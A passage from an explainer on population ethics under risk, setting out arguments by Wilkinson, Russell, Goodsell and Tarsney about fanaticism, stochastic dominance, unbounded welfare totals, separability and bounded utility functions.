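The gamble is more likely to reach every level, including those not in the table, so by stochastic dominance it must be better. Yet if she spent years researching and discovered the exact value of n, she would conclude that the gamble was no better, whatever n is. Wilkinson asks why she should need the research when she already knows what she would conclude from it. He finds this more absurd than fanaticism, so he recommends accepting fanaticism. For probabilities much smaller than 10 per cent, the argument needs a much wider spread of uncertainty about the past.

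Russell replies that the premises of this argument contradict each other. Wilkinson relies on the principle that if one option would be no better than another whatever the answer to some question, it is no better now. But fanaticism allows us to construct St Petersburg tickets like Lin's. If we slightly improve every prize of ticket B, B is better than A by stochastic dominance. Yet whichever prize B yields, it is no better than an unresolved A, so the principle implies that B is not better now. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and the principle must therefore reject fanaticism, which is the opposite of what Wilkinson concluded.

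A bounded function of total welfare satisfies both of these principles but violates Background Independence. For some values of n it therefore ranks the gamble higher, and the research is worth doing. The Egyptology objection remains, because it does not depend on any principle about learning. Russell counts this as a real drawback, but he finds neither argument for fanaticism persuasive and does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

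### Unbounded totals

Someone who simply adds up welfare would give the 100 people their gamble and ignore the ancient Egyptians. But *A St Petersburg Paradox for risky welfare aggregation* (Goodsell 2021) shows that unbounded totals also conflict with principles about individual prospects and unaffected people.

He starts from a version of anteriority that covers people who may never exist. Under this principle, two options are equally good if every possible person is equally likely to exist in both and, given that they exist, has the same chance of each welfare level. In his example, God tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, which happens on toss n, and then presses either a red or a blue button at random. A representative of Saturn has arranged for the blue button to create 2ⁿ people there. We have to choose whether the red or the blue button creates 2ⁿ people on Jupiter. Everyone created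 will have the same good life.

If we choose red, God always creates 2ⁿ people, on one planet or the other. If we choose blue, God creates either nobody or 2ⁿ people on each planet.

| People created | Probability if we choose red | Probability if we choose blue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Every possible person has the same chance of existing under either choice, so by anteriority the two choices are equally good. But the only difference between them is that red gives an even chance of two people where blue gives an even chance of nobody. If adding two people with good lives is an improvement, then red is better by stochastic dominance.

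Unlike the hotel case, where ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance conflicted with infinitely many guests, this case has only finitely many people who ever exist, and nobody's life is better than anyone else's. Our choice also depends on what the representative of Saturn did, although we can't affect Saturn. If the Saturnians depended on the red button, blue would be the better choice for Jupiter. Goodsell adds that we could move the coin tosses into the past and replace Saturn with the Egypt of Ramesses II, and he concludes that Parfit's objection to averaging is not decisive.

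A similar conflict arises for just two people if there is no limit to how well a life can go. In one option, a single St Petersburg gamble sets both Ann's and Ben's welfare, so each gets 2, 4, 8 and so on. In the other, they get gambles A and B from the fourth section, so an extra coin toss gives one of them 2 and the other twice what the single gamble pays. Each person's chances are the same as before, but the total is always higher:

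| St Petersburg prize | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total if Ann and Ben share the prize's fate | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Total if the extra coin separates them | 6 | 10 | 18 | 34 |

Russell turns this into an argument against separability by replacing Ann and Ben with two galaxies and lowering every amount in the second option by 1. Each galaxy's prospect is then worse than in the first option. If we could judge each galaxy without considering the other, the second option would have to be worse overall, but the two options now have identical totals.

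We could still hold that unaffected people are irrelevant when there are only finitely many possible outcomes. This restricted principle is consistent with stochastic dominance and is enough for Beckstead and Thomas's argument. But Russell doubts that we can justify it without also justifying the unrestricted principle, which is false if totals are unbounded.

### A limit for each life

Goodsell gives up anteriority because he thinks stochastic dominance is more fundamental. He would consider keeping anteriority for cases in which only finitely many people could ever exist. This restriction excludes the planets example, where there is no limit to the number of people who might be created, but it does not exclude the example of Ann and Ben.

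Bounding each person's utility excludes the case of Ann and Ben. Suppose that every life has a utility from 0 to 1 and that social utility is the sum. Then neither Ann nor Ben can face a St Petersburg gamble in their own utility. In a group of fixed size, ex ante Pareto, separability and stochastic dominance all hold, and Goodsell shows that the restricted form of anteriority is consistent with his other axioms.

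However, the total still has no limit unless the number of people is also limited. A thousand lives with a welfare of 1 total 1,000, and 10²⁷ such lives total 10²⁷. Barrett's donor would still leave 1,000 people to die for a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of creating 10²⁷ happy lives. The planets example is also unaffected, since everybody in it has the same welfare.

To bound the total as well, we have to make additional people count for less. Russell describes a model that does this without violating separability. It divides the world into a near part and a far part, gives each a bounded utility, and adds the two. Suppose a galaxy with n happy people has utility n/(n + 100), and one galaxy has 100 people and another has 900. Their utilities are 0.5 and 0.9, or 1.4 in total. If the 100 people moved to the larger galaxy and were just as happy there, the total would fall to 0.91. If they died instead, no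 number of new people in the larger galaxy could make up for the loss, because that galaxy's utility can rise by at most 0.1. Discounting people according to when they live has the same kind of effect, with dates in place of galaxies.

The LessWrong post *utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* mentions two other options. One is to apply a bounded function such as the arctangent to the total, which again conflicts with ex ante Pareto and Background Independence. The other, which Tarsney has defended, is to rank options only when the total in one stochastically dominates the total in the other. A tiny chance of an enormous total is then neither better nor worse than a modest sure total, unless uncertainty about the welfare of unaffected people makes one dominate. The 100 people's gamble is also unranked against the alternative if only their welfare counts, because it is more likely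 to reach a total of 200 but less likely to reach 100. But if the government is uncertain enough about how much welfare there was in the distant past, the gamble dominates and the government must allow it.
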